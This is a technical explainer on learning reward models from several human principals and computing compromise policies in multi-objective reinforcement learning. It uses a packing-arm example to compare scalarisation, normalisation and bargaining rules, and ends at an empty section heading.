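An engineer who cannot describe gentle motion may be able to show it by guiding the robot arm by hand while it packs a few dozen boxes. Inverse reinforcement learning can learn a reward model from these demonstrations. It usually assumes that the probability of the engineer choosing a motion grows exponentially with the total reward that motion earns. Occasional clumsy movements are therefore unlikely under the model, but they do not contradict it.

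Peschl and colleagues use the adversarial version, which trains two networks against each other. A policy $\pi$ tries to imitate the expert, while a discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert and not from the policy:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The function $f$ inside the discriminator becomes the reward model. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with $f$ competing against the logarithm of the policy's own probability for the action. Training fits $f$ with a cross-entropy loss, as in LEMUR, but the labels now record whether the expert or the policy produced each action. The policy meanwhile learns from the reward

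$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is high for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

Suppose the arm is holding a fragile box and can either slow down or carry on. The expert slows down 80% of the time and the untrained policy 20% of the time. If both meet this situation equally often, the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.8 that slowing down came from the expert, so the policy receives a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, for slowing down and −1.39 for carrying on. The policy therefore slows down more often, until it does so 80% of the time and both rewards reach zero. The discriminator then can't distinguish the policy from the expert, so $D$ is one half for both actions, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probabilities, which is −0.22 for slowing down and −1.61 for carrying on.

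Peschl and colleagues run this procedure once for each expert, then keep the resulting rewards fixed while learning their weights.

Demonstrations give the learner a lot of information about good behaviour, whereas a comparison between two clumsy clips shows only which is less clumsy. But the principal has to be able to perform the task. People can't control MO-Cheetah's legs by hand, so Adikari and colleagues had to train artificial experts on the teachers' true utilities to include demonstrations in their tests. Demonstrations also reflect both what people want and what they can do. If the engineer guides the arm slowly because the controls are awkward, the reward model will learn to reward slowness. Comparisons avoid this problem because people can recognise better motion than they can produce.

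### When nobody recorded who gave which label

Everything so far depends on knowing which principal gave each answer. If the manager, the engineer and their colleagues on other shifts all labelled clips at one terminal under a shared login, the developers would know that the answers reflect at least two points of view, but not who gave each answer.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a mixture of reward models, one for each group, using an expectation-maximisation algorithm. They tested it on language models but expect their findings to extend to reinforcement learning in general. Expectation-maximisation is a standard technique for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, which in this case is the group that each annotator belongs to. It begins with a guess at each group's reward model and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates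 how likely each annotator is to belong to each group. If annotator $n$ gave the answers $y_{n1}, y_{n2}, \dots$ and group $k$ makes up a share $\lambda_k$ of the annotators, the probability is

$$q_{nk} = \frac{\lambda_k \prod_i P_k(y_{ni})}{\sum_{l} \lambda_{l} \prod_i P_{l}(y_{ni})},$$

where $P_k(y_{ni})$ is the probability that the current model for group $k$ gives to the answer. The maximisation step retrains each group's reward model on everybody's labels, counting annotator $n$'s labels with weight $q_{nk}$, and updates the group shares. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

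If two groups of annotators are equally common, the first group's model might put the chance that an annotator picks the faster clip in a pair at 73%, and the second group's model might put it at 27%. An annotator who picks the faster clip in three of four pairs then has an 88% chance of belonging to the first group. The next round therefore weights that person's labels by 0.88 when training the first model and by 0.12 when training the second.

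This only works if the developers know which labels came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about anonymous labels also applies when each person gives only one answer. If half the people at the terminal always prefer the faster clip and half always prefer the slower one, the labels look the same as if everyone chose at random. Two answers per person are enough to tell these cases apart, because someone with a firm preference picks the same speed both times, while someone who is indifferent gives mixed answers half the time. The developers don't need names, since a pseudonym or session number is enough to link a person's answers.

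Even with linked answers, someone has to choose the number of groups, and a different starting guess can lead to different groups. If only a few people hold a view, the algorithm may fit the data almost as well by treating their answers as noise in a larger group. Because the groups are also statistical constructions, no member of "people who mostly like fast clips" has the authority to say that the reward model misrepresents the group's preferences, whereas the engineer can inspect the engineer's model and object.

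### When a teacher cannot choose

Sometimes a teacher cannot say which of two clips is better. For example, the engineer may see one clip that spares the grippers but strains the joints, and another that does the reverse. Labelling this pair a tie would be wrong, because a tie trains the network to give both clips the same score. Mu and colleagues nevertheless use the same label for ties and unclear cases. In a small trial with human teachers, Adikari and colleagues labelled clips themselves and could skip pairs they found incomparable. Skipping avoids a false label, but it removes the pairs that show where the teacher's own aims conflict.

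Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer, in addition to preferring the first clip, preferring the second, and being indifferent. They focus on cases where a teacher gives this answer because objectives conflict, though a teacher may also give it because the clips are unclear. They cite psychological research in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and experiments in which people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

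Their model starts from a vector $\delta$, which holds the difference between the two clips on each of $d$ objectives. They ask three things of any reasonable model:

- If one clip is far better on every objective, the likeliest answer is a preference for it, whichever clip it is.
- If the clips are equal on every objective, the likeliest answer is indifference.
- If one clip is far better on some objectives and far worse on the others, the likeliest answer is "incomparable".

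They then prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a loss that is convex in $\delta$ for all four answers. With a convex loss, such as the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a training procedure that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point.

Drago and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that incomparability is symmetric, so two incomparable clips remain incomparable when they swap places. Pairs of clips can be arranged along a line. At one end, clip 1 is far better for the grippers and far worse for the joints. At the other end the reverse is true, and in the middle the clips are equal. The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. If that loss is convex, the probability may rise and then fall along the line, but once it starts to fall it must approach zero. An answer whose probability doesn't approach zero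 at either end must therefore have the same probability everywhere.

"Incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers at both ends, so its probability stays above one quarter there and must be a constant, $c$. Indifference must be more likely than $c$ in the middle and less likely at the ends, so its probability falls toward zero in both directions. The two probabilities can't sum to more than one in the middle, so $c$ is less than one half. At each end, the preferences for clip 1 and clip 2 therefore share more than half of the probability. Neither can exceed $c$ there, so neither can approach zero, and both must also be constant. The probability of indifference would then have to be constant too, but it must vary, so no such model can exist.

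Training may not find the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error for a model whose utilities are linear in known features. Part of the bound grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best fit. Losing convexity matters less for LEMUR's networks, because their training loss is already non-convex in the parameters.

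The model that Drago and colleagues propose extends Bradley–Terry. It gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefers clip 1 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Prefers clip 2 | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Indifferent | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\text{std}(\delta) + \beta$ |

The standard deviation of $\delta$ measures how much the objectives disagree, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how readily the teacher answers "incomparable" or expresses indifference. For example, with two objectives and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, if clip 1 is 4 points better on both objectives, the teacher has a 94% chance of preferring it under the model. If clip 1 is 4 points better on one and 4 points worse on the other, the teacher has a 78% chance of answering "incomparable".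 If the clips are equal on both, indifference is the most likely answer, at 48%.

Drago and colleagues study one expert with several objectives, but the same model could be used inside each principal's reward model, without requiring anybody to state numerical weights. With two objectives, the model can recover both from sufficiently varied answers, except for which is which and how strongly they diverge. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives would produce the same answers. The model can always recover the sum of the objectives, and LEMUR's policy training needs only a single number per teacher. But an engineer who calls two clips incomparable has declined to combine gripper wear and joint wear into one score, and training on the sum combines them despite that answer.

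## How is a set of compromise policies computed?

Once each principal has a reward model, most methods choose a weight for each model, train a policy on the weighted sum of their scores, and repeat this with other weights. The quality of the set of policies depends on which compromises a weighted sum can reach. Producing the set takes less compute when the training runs can share more of their work.

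### What weighted sums can reach

Weighted sums are popular because they can be taken one step at a time:

$$w_A \sum_t \gamma^t r_A(s_t,a_t) + w_B \sum_t \gamma^t r_B(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big( w_A\, r_A(s_t,a_t) + w_B\, r_B(s_t,a_t) \big)$$

The agent can treat the bracketed term on the right as an ordinary reward, so any single-reward algorithm will maximise the weighted return. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) call this decomposition because it turns one problem with several objectives into several single-objective problems.

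For the packing arm, let $w$ be the manager's policy weight and $1-w$ the engineer's. Each policy's score is then a straight line in $w$.

| Policy | Returns to A and B | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13, 2 | $2 + 11w$ | $w > 3/7$ |
| Q | 9, 5 | $5 + 4w$ | $4/11 < w < 3/7$ |
| R | 6, 6 | $6$ | never |
| S | 2, 9 | $9 - 7w$ | $w < 4/11$ |
| T | 5, 4 | $4 + w$ | never |

The winning score is lowest at $w = 4/11$, where Q and S tie at about 6.45. R scores 6 at any weight, so it always loses by at least 0.45 points. On a plot of the returns, R lies below the straight line from Q to S, where the Pareto front bends inward.

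Q is easy to miss because training produces it only when $w$ is between about 0.36 and 0.43. If the developers train five policies with $w$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they get S twice and P three times. With six evenly spaced weights, they also get Q, because one of the weights happens to be 0.4.

### Mixing policies between episodes

Missing R may not matter, because the arm can choose randomly between Q and S before each shift. If it runs Q with probability 0.6 and S otherwise, the average return is $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.2$ for the manager and $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.6$ for the engineer, so both do better than the 6 they would get from R. Any probability of Q between 4/7 and 3/4 gives both of them at least 6.

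Felten and colleagues point out that, for dents in general, a mixture of policies gives better average returns than the policies inside the dent. If the principals care about average returns and accept mixing, they therefore need only the convex coverage set, which can be found with weighted sums. This also holds if they judge the averages by a non-linear rule, such as taking the lower of the two, provided that raising one principal's average never lowers a policy's score. They can then use weighted sums to find Q and S, and the rule to set the odds of the coin that chooses between them.

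The arm has to follow one policy for the whole shift. If it tossed the coin at every step, it might begin one of Q's fast swings and finish with one of S's slow ones, which could be worse than following either policy throughout. Averaging the two networks' parameters could also produce a policy worse than both.

Mixing is less attractive when each shift matters in its own right. No single shift delivers 6.2 and 6.6. The principals get 9 and 5 on some shifts and 2 and 9 on others. Suppose that the value of a shift is the lower of the two returns, and that each policy's returns hardly vary from shift to shift. R is then worth 6 every time, while the mixture is worth 5 on Q's shifts and 2 on S's, an average of 3.8. But the lower of the mixture's two average returns is 6.2. The comparison depends on whether the rule $g$ applies to the average or to each episode:

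$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[g(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one episode. The left-hand side is the scalarised expected return and the right-hand side is the expected scalarised return. They are equal when $g$ is a weighted sum, but usually not otherwise. Felten and colleagues recommend the scalarised expected return for repeated decisions such as investments, and the expected scalarised return where every outcome is critical, as in cancer detection. Both cases arise with the packing arm. Wear builds up over months, so the engineer can reasonably think in averages, but a manager with an urgent order on one of S's shifts needs the arm to be fast on that shift, whatever its average speed.

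Sometimes mixing is impossible, for example because a safety inspector has approved the arm on condition that it behaves the same way every day. The principals then need one deterministic policy, and a method that cannot find R deprives them of a real option. Chebyshev scalarisation can find it. This method takes an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, with the best return available to each principal, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

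$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i \,\lvert z_i - V_i^{\pi} \rvert$$

The ideal point for the arm is (13, 9). R falls short of it by 7 points for A and 3 for B. With weights of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, both shortfalls come to 2.1. The largest weighted shortfall is 2.8 for Q, 3.3 for S and 4.9 for P, so R is the best compromise under these weights.

The drawback is that a maximum cannot be split into a separate reward for each step, so when Felten and colleagues trained agents with this rule, they also had to give the policy network the reward collected so far. They tested the agents on a small puzzle with an inward-curving front, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. The agents found compromises between the two extremes that a weighted-sum method missed, but they explored too little and sometimes missed an extreme that the weighted sum always found.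 LEMUR uses weighted sums by default, so it misses policies like R unless that setting is changed.

### Six policies with one memory

LEMUR trains its policies with MORL/D, the framework that Felten and colleagues built around decomposition. It keeps six policies, each with its own weights over the teachers, and the weights start out evenly spaced. Every policy learns by soft actor-critic, an algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from taking it. Policy $i$ maximises

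$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \mathbf{w}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big)\right].$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ holds the learned scores, one for each teacher, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the policy weights. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so the entropy term rewards the robot for continuing to try different movements. The constant $\alpha$ scales this reward.

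Training the six policies separately would take about six times as much experience as training one. To avoid this, all six store their experience in one replay buffer and learn from it. Each entry records a state, an action, the next state and the vector of scores, none of which depends on the weights of the policy that acted. Suppose a step scores 3 for teacher A and 1 for teacher B. The reward is 2.6 for a policy with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.4 for a policy with the weights reversed. Both policies can learn from the step, whichever one took it. Neighbouring policies also copy network parameters from each other.

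Sharing experience requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions another policy chose. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, but PPO, a common alternative, needs fresh data from the policy it is improving. When Adikari and colleagues substituted PPO on MO-Cheetah, LEMUR learned far more slowly over the same number of steps. The oracle, which is the same agent trained on the teachers' true utilities, also learned far more slowly, so errors in the learned rewards cannot explain the slowdown.

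They also tested LEMUR on MO-Cheetah without the shared buffer, which hurt performance more than removing either the relabelling of old rewards, described below, or the initial exploration phase. They suggest that the buffer helps because each policy benefits from the varied experience of the others. A simpler explanation is that sharing gives each policy more data. Training on MO-Cheetah lasts 750,000 steps, so six policies with separate buffers would each have only 125,000 steps to learn from if they split the steps equally. A run with separate buffers and six times as many steps would show how much the variety contributes.

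### Why stored rewards go out of date

When the reward models are still being learned, the rewards stored in a shared buffer become outdated. Each teacher on MO-Cheetah answers questions in 13 sessions, and the reward models change after each session. Suppose a teacher's model first scores a hard landing at −0.2 and, several sessions later, at −1.5. Hard landings from early in training are still in the buffer at −0.2. The critic trains on old and new entries together, so it learns a value for hard landings that matches no version of the model.

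Even harmless changes to a reward model can make the critic's estimates less accurate. The learned scale has an arbitrary zero, so a retrained model may give every step a slightly higher score. Recent steps would then score higher than old ones merely because the robot took them later.

After each update to the reward models, LEMUR relabels every stored step, replacing its outdated scores with scores from the current models. The states and actions remain valid because the robot actually made those movements. Relabelling requires no further questions to the teachers and no further robot movement, only one pass through each teacher's small network per step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of teachers. The critics' estimates are still based on the old scores, so the critics need some training on the new ones.

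Returns on MO-Cheetah fell modestly without relabelling, possibly because the reward models settle early. Every question uses clips from the exploration phase, so later sessions may change the scores very little. Relabelling would probably matter more if the clips came from the latest policies or if a principal changed their mind.

### Moving the weights during training

Evenly spaced weights can waste effort, as the packing arm shows: three of the six policies end up as P. MORL/D can adjust the weights during training by a rule from Pareto simulated annealing, a method from 1998. The rule compares policy $i$ with policy $k$, the non-dominated policy whose returns are closest to its own, and changes the weight on each principal $j$:

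$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \delta\, w_{ij} & \text{if } V_j^{\pi_i} \ge V_j^{\pi_k} \\ w_{ij}/\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\delta$ is slightly above 1, typically 1.05, though Felten and colleagues used 1.1. If a policy already serves the manager better than its neighbour does, its weight on the manager increases, so the two policies move apart.

Moving the weights apart can leave gaps in the set of policies. In the example with five weights, training finds only P and S. The policy at 0.5 has P's returns, which are better for the manager than S's, so its weight on the manager rises. The policy at 0.25 has S's returns, so its weight on the manager falls. Both weights move away from the narrow range in which Q is best.

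With six weights, the policy trained with a weight of 0.4 on the manager reaches Q, but the adjustment rule can later move it away. Q's nearest neighbour is P, which is better for the manager and worse for the engineer. With $\delta$ at 1.1, one adjustment therefore changes the manager's weight from 0.4 to about 0.36 and the engineer's from 0.6 to 0.66. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the manager's is 0.355, just below the point where S overtakes Q, so further training would turn the policy into S. To avoid such losses, Felten and colleagues keep an archive with a copy of every non-dominated policy found so far.

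The rule would do better than in these examples on a robot that can move at any speed, where the front has many more policies and returns change gradually. But optimistic linear support, one of the adaptive schemes in Felten and colleagues' survey, finds the gap easily by training at the weights where the best known policies tie. P and S tie at $w = 7/18$, or about 0.39, and training there gives Q.

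The experimental evidence for adjusting the weights is thin. Felten and colleagues tested the rule on a similar running robot with handwritten rewards. Combined with a shared buffer, it generally gave policies that covered more of the space of trade-offs, but no version was clearly best for users with randomly chosen weights. On MO-Cheetah, Adikari and colleagues compared the rule with fixed weights and with weights drawn at random for every update. All three gave both teachers similar returns. Adikari and colleagues kept the rule for stability and better coverage in other environments, but they report this comparison only for MO-Cheetah.

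The result with random weights also suggests that MO-Cheetah is a poor test of any method of choosing weights. The random weights average one half for each teacher, so all six policies were in effect learning the same equal-weights compromise. Yet each teacher's best return was about as high as when the policies specialised. The two teachers' profiles are so close that one policy can apparently serve both almost as well as two could.

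### One policy for every set of weights

LEMUR keeps six policies in every environment. That may be plenty for two principals, but the number needed grows quickly as the number of principals increases. In steps of 0.2, there are 6 ways to divide the weight between two principals, 21 for three, 56 for four and 2,002 for ten. With four principals, six policies would be enough for one devoted to each principal and two compromises.

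In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) train one network that takes the weights as an input, instead of keeping separate policies. The manager and the engineer could then try a weight of 0.38 or 0.41 and watch the arm's behaviour change without further training.

Their method, envelope Q-learning, extends a standard algorithm in which a network estimates the return from each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Here the estimate $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ is a vector with one entry per objective. After each step, training moves it towards the target

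$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

The search over $\mathbf{w}'$ is unusual because it lets an update use what the network has learned for other weights. Suppose the current weights are 0.4 for the manager and 0.6 for the engineer, and the network's best estimate for those weights is (5, 4), which scores 4.4. For equal weights, it has already learned an estimate of (9, 5), which scores 6.6 under the current weights, so the target uses it. An ordinary update would consider only the estimates for the current weights and build on (5, 4), and the network would have to relearn the better behaviour later.

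Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update brings the utilities for every set of weights to their best possible values. The proof covers exact updates on a complete table of estimates, which a neural network only approximates. They first train the network to match the whole target vector, which gives realistic estimates. Because this goal alone is hard to optimise, they gradually switch to matching only the vector's weighted sum.

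Mu and colleagues combined envelope Q-learning with rewards learned from comparisons. Envelope Q-learning has to compare the estimates for all available actions, which is possible for a lander with a few engine commands but not for a robot whose joints can take any torque. Adikari and colleagues therefore replaced it with MORL/D when they adapted Mu and colleagues' method to their robots. CAPQL, a 2023 method, also feeds the weights into a network but works on such robots because it trains with soft actor-critic, which doesn't have to compare every action.

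A single network can also forget what it learned for one set of weights when it trains on another, because it uses the same parameters for both. Felten and colleagues saw CAPQL's performance sometimes drop on the running robot and suspected that forgetting was the cause. Their own version, with six separate networks, did as well or better by most measures. A known remedy is to replay each stored step under earlier weights as well as current ones.

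Adding principals barely enlarges the network. It needs one output per action for each principal, so with four possible actions it needs 8 outputs for two principals and 40 for ten. But the network has to perform well across a space of weights that gains a dimension with every added principal, and nobody can check all of that space. If there are six separate policies instead, the principals can inspect each one before they choose.

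### Steps that help every principal

Gradient methods look for a compromise without fixing any weights in advance. At each update, they ask which small change to the policy's parameters would improve everyone's return. Let $\mathbf{g}_i$ be the gradient for principal $i$, the direction in parameter space that raises that principal's return fastest. The standard approach, described by He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

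$$\min_{c} \; \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\, \mathbf{g}_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i c_i = 1$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the manager's gradient is (3, 1) while the engineer's is (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1, 1). A small step in that direction raises the manager's return at a rate of 4 and leaves the engineer's unchanged. The shortest weighted average puts a quarter of the weight on the manager, which gives (0, 1). A small step in this direction raises both returns at a rate of 1.

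If the shortest average has length zero, then to a first approximation no small step helps every principal, and the method stops at this Pareto stationary point. Every Pareto-optimal policy in the interior of the parameter space is stationary, but so are many policies that are not Pareto optimal. For example, T could be stationary even though Q is better for both principals, if every gradual path from T to Q first makes one of them worse off. A policy is also stationary whenever a single principal's gradient is zero, even if the others could still gain a lot. Stationarity therefore guarantees much less than Pareto optimality. He and Maghsudi give the definition of Pareto optimality when they describe a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

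The number of operations needed to find the average grows with the square of the number of objectives $n$ and in proportion to the number of parameters $d$, because the method compares every gradient with every other. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate about $10^{12}$ operations and call this infeasible. Training a model of that size on a few dozen words takes about as much arithmetic, so the number of operations alone is not a great obstacle. Computing and storing ten separate gradients is harder, because they fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Neither the arithmetic nor the gradients are a problem for the small networks that control simulated robots.

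He and Maghsudi's method replaces each gradient with a single number that measures how much better a response scored than expected. Choosing the weights then takes a number of operations proportional to $n$, though every reward model must still score every response.

For several principals, the larger difficulty is that a run produces a single policy, and nobody has chosen the compromise it represents. The weights $c_i$ change at every update and depend on the gradients, not on anyone's view of how much the manager or the engineer should count. The final policy also depends on the initial one. The developers could repeat the run from other initial policies and collect the results, but they could not request a policy that puts slightly less wear on the grippers.

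## Can the learned rewards be compared between principals?

A weighted sum adds the manager's points to the engineer's, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same for both. The reward models give no reason to think it is, because each model learns from comparisons between clips, and nobody is asked to weigh one principal's gain against the other's loss.

### What the answers determine

Comparisons leave the zero point of each principal's reward scale arbitrary, which can cause problems even with a single principal. Suppose an episode ends when an order is complete, which takes a fast policy 400 steps and a slow one 600. Without discounting, an extra 0.1 points per step adds 40 points to the fast policy's return and 60 to the slow one's, which may reverse their ranking. Comparisons of 50-step clips would not reveal the problem, because the constant adds 5 points to every clip. If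 the arm works shifts of fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change their ranking.

The size of the scale looks better determined. Drago and colleagues note that ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons identify a reward completely except for the added constant. But the unit in which they identify it is the teacher's own inconsistency. Let $U_i$ be what principal $i$ cares about and $\beta_i$ how closely that principal's answers follow it:

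$$P_i(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_i\,[U_i(\sigma^1)-U_i(\sigma^2)]\big)}$$

The fitted reward is then $\beta_i U_i$ plus a constant, and no number of comparisons can separate the two factors.

For example, the manager and the engineer may care equally about a pair of clips but disagree about which is better. The engineer labels clips in a quiet office and picks the gentler one 95% of the time. The manager labels them between phone calls and picks the faster one 73% of the time. The learned rewards for the two clips differ by about 3 points for the engineer and 1 for the manager, so a sum with equal weights favors the engineer's choice because the manager was distracted. The consistency of someone's labels depends partly on how much they care about the outcome, but also on their attention, eyesight and experience, and on the quality of the video.

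Demonstrations have the same limitation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers experts whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. It proves that their behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change, neither of which affects the ranking of policies from a given starting point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same result. Both proofs require knowing how consistently the expert chooses better actions. Without that knowledge, an expert who has little at stake but chooses consistently can't be distinguished from one who has more at stake but chooses less consistently.

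### When the answers are perfectly consistent

If a teacher never makes a mistake and the reward model scores the preferred clip higher in every pair, multiplying all the scores by a larger number always improves the fit, so the best-fitting scale is infinite. For a pair with a gap of 1 point, tripling the scores reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.31 to 0.05, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. In practice the scores stop growing because the developers penalise large parameters (regularisation) or stop training, neither of which depends on the teacher.

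The scripted teachers in the experiments by Adikari and colleagues answer without error by default, so this applies to their reward models. LEMUR multiplies the learned scores directly by the policy weights. Its networks all have the same design and learn from the same number of answers, which probably keeps their scales similar. There is less reason to expect similar scales with human teachers, who differ in how carefully they answer.

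### What a change of units does to the choice

The five policies for the packing arm show how much can depend on the units. The table applies three rules to the original returns, to the returns with B's tripled, and to the returns with 10 added to B's. The second rule picks the policy whose lower return is highest, and the third picks the one with the largest product of returns.

| Rule | Original returns | B's returns tripled | 10 added to B's returns |
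|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | P | S | P |
| Highest lower return | R | Q | P |
| Largest product | Q | Q | P |

Neither tripling B's returns nor adding 10 to them changes B's preferences. But tripling them changes the policy with the highest equal-weight sum from P, the manager's favourite, to the engineer's favourite. Q still has the highest product because every policy's product triples. Adding 10 to B's returns raises every equal-weight sum by 5, so P still has the highest sum, but the choice of policy changes under the other two rules.

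Oddly, raising B's scores in the last column makes the arm serve A. The lower-return rule depends only on the lower of the two returns, and with 10 extra points B's no longer appears to be the lower one. The extra points also change the product from $V_A V_B$ to $V_A V_B + 10\,V_A$, which gives more weight to A's return. The choice moves from Q to P once the constant exceeds 4.75.

The same policies remain on the Pareto front after both changes, because dominance depends only on the order of each principal's own returns, which neither change affects. Q and R still dominate T, whatever scale each principal uses. The convex coverage set is also unchanged, since P, Q and S each remain best for some choice of weights. R is still excluded from that set because the line from Q to S stays straight and R stays below it.

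This is a strong practical reason to compute a set of policies before choosing one, but the set is safe only if the search finds every policy in it. With the original returns, a search over six evenly spaced weights found Q when the manager's weight was 0.4. With B's returns tripled, Q scores highest only when that weight is between about 0.63 and 0.69. The same six weights then produce S four times and P twice. The search misses Q, the only balanced policy of the three, and neither principal would know that a difference in labelling habits was the cause.

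### Dividing by the principal's own best return

One remedy expresses each principal's return as a fraction of what that principal could get alone. Peschl and colleagues do something close to this in MORAL. They divide each learned reward $f_i$ by the size of the return that expert $i$'s imitation policy earns on it:

$$\bar f_i(s,a) = \frac{f_i(s,a)}{\lvert J_i(\pi_i^*)\rvert}$$

They wanted to keep the learning of the weights stable, because if one reward produced very large scores, a single pairwise answer could rule out most of the possible weights. They were not trying to make the experts' rewards comparable, which is less necessary here because the learned weights can compensate for a difference in scale.

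If P is the manager's own policy and S the engineer's, the formula divides A's returns by 13 and B's by 9. Q then has the highest equal-weight sum, narrowly ahead of P. Tripling B's returns no longer changes the result, because the divisor triples too. Adding a constant still can, because the formula subtracts nothing, and 10 extra points on each of B's returns put P back in first place. If B's returns were instead all 8.9 points lower, S would earn 0.1 under B, the division would multiply B's returns by ten, and S would have the highest sum by a wide margin.

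For rewards learned by adversarial imitation, the formula can even magnify the effect of consistency. Under ideal training, as in the earlier example of the fragile box, $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. An expert who slows down 80% of the time receives an average reward of −0.50 per decision, and one who slows down 95% of the time receives −0.20. Dividing by the absolute values of these averages widens the reward gap between slowing down and carrying on from 1.39 to 2.8 for the first expert and from 2.94 to 14.8 for the second. The more consistent expert's influence therefore rises from about twice the other's to more than five times. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the effect may be smaller, but more data would not remove it because it comes from the definition of the divisor.

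### Fixing the zero

Fixing both the zero and the unit takes two reference points. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, set each principal's worst possible return to 0 and the best to 1:

$$\bar V_i^{\pi} = \frac{V_i^{\pi}-\min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}{\max_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}$$

This cancels any added constant and any change of scale. On the five policies, all three rules in the table now pick Q. The method assumes that going from worst to best matters equally to everyone, so a principal who hardly cares how the arm moves gets as much influence as one whose job depends on it.

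Using the worst case as a reference point also lets a policy nobody would run change the choice. Suppose the developers find a sixth policy that slams boxes down and breaks the grippers, with returns of 3 to A and −40 to B. Nobody would run it, since Q is better for both principals. But B's range now stretches from −40 to 9, which squeezes B's returns from the original policies into the top seventh of the scale, and all three rules switch from Q to P. The engineer ends up with the worst of the original policies because the developers found a far worse one. Finding the true minimum would also mean training the arm to do as badly as possible, in situations that few of the reward model's training clips cover.

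A random policy is easier to run and gives a less extreme zero, though random flailing has no particular claim to be anyone's baseline. It is more natural to use whatever would happen if the principals failed to agree. In Nash bargaining, a model of negotiation from economics, each principal's gain is the return minus the fallback return $d_i$, and the rule maximises the product of the gains:

$$\max_\pi \prod_i \big(V_i^{\pi}-d_i\big) \quad \text{with } V_i^{\pi} > d_i \text{ for every } i$$

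If the arm currently runs T, then P and S drop out because each makes one principal worse off than now. Q has gains of 4 and 1, and R has gains of 1 and 2, so Q wins with a product of 4 against 2. Tripling B's returns triples both products, and adding a constant to them has no effect because the same reward model also scores the fallback, so Q still wins. The principals' units therefore don't need to be compared. But the choice now depends heavily on the fallback. If the arm's default is a slow mode worth 1 point to A and 4 to B, the products are 8 for Q and 10 for R, and R wins. Whoever sets the default therefore has bargaining power, which is reasonable if the default is a real contract or an existing practice and arbitrary if a developer picked it for convenience.

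A theoretical paper on learning from several parties has used two different zeros in successive versions. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, put each party's zero at its worst available action, and mentioned a reference policy as an alternative. A revised version adds one fixed constant to everybody's rewards, large enough to keep every return positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the constant cancels from every comparison but may change which policy the product selects, so their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. The effect is easy to see on the packing arm. Adding $c$ to both returns turns their product into

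$$V_A V_B + c\,(V_A+V_B) + c^2,$$

and for large $c$ the middle term decides. With 20 points added to each return, P wins by 726 to 725, and with any larger constant the product rule makes the same choice as the sum. A developer who adds a large constant for safety may therefore believe that the agent follows the product rule when in effect it follows the sum.

### Ranking by share of policy space

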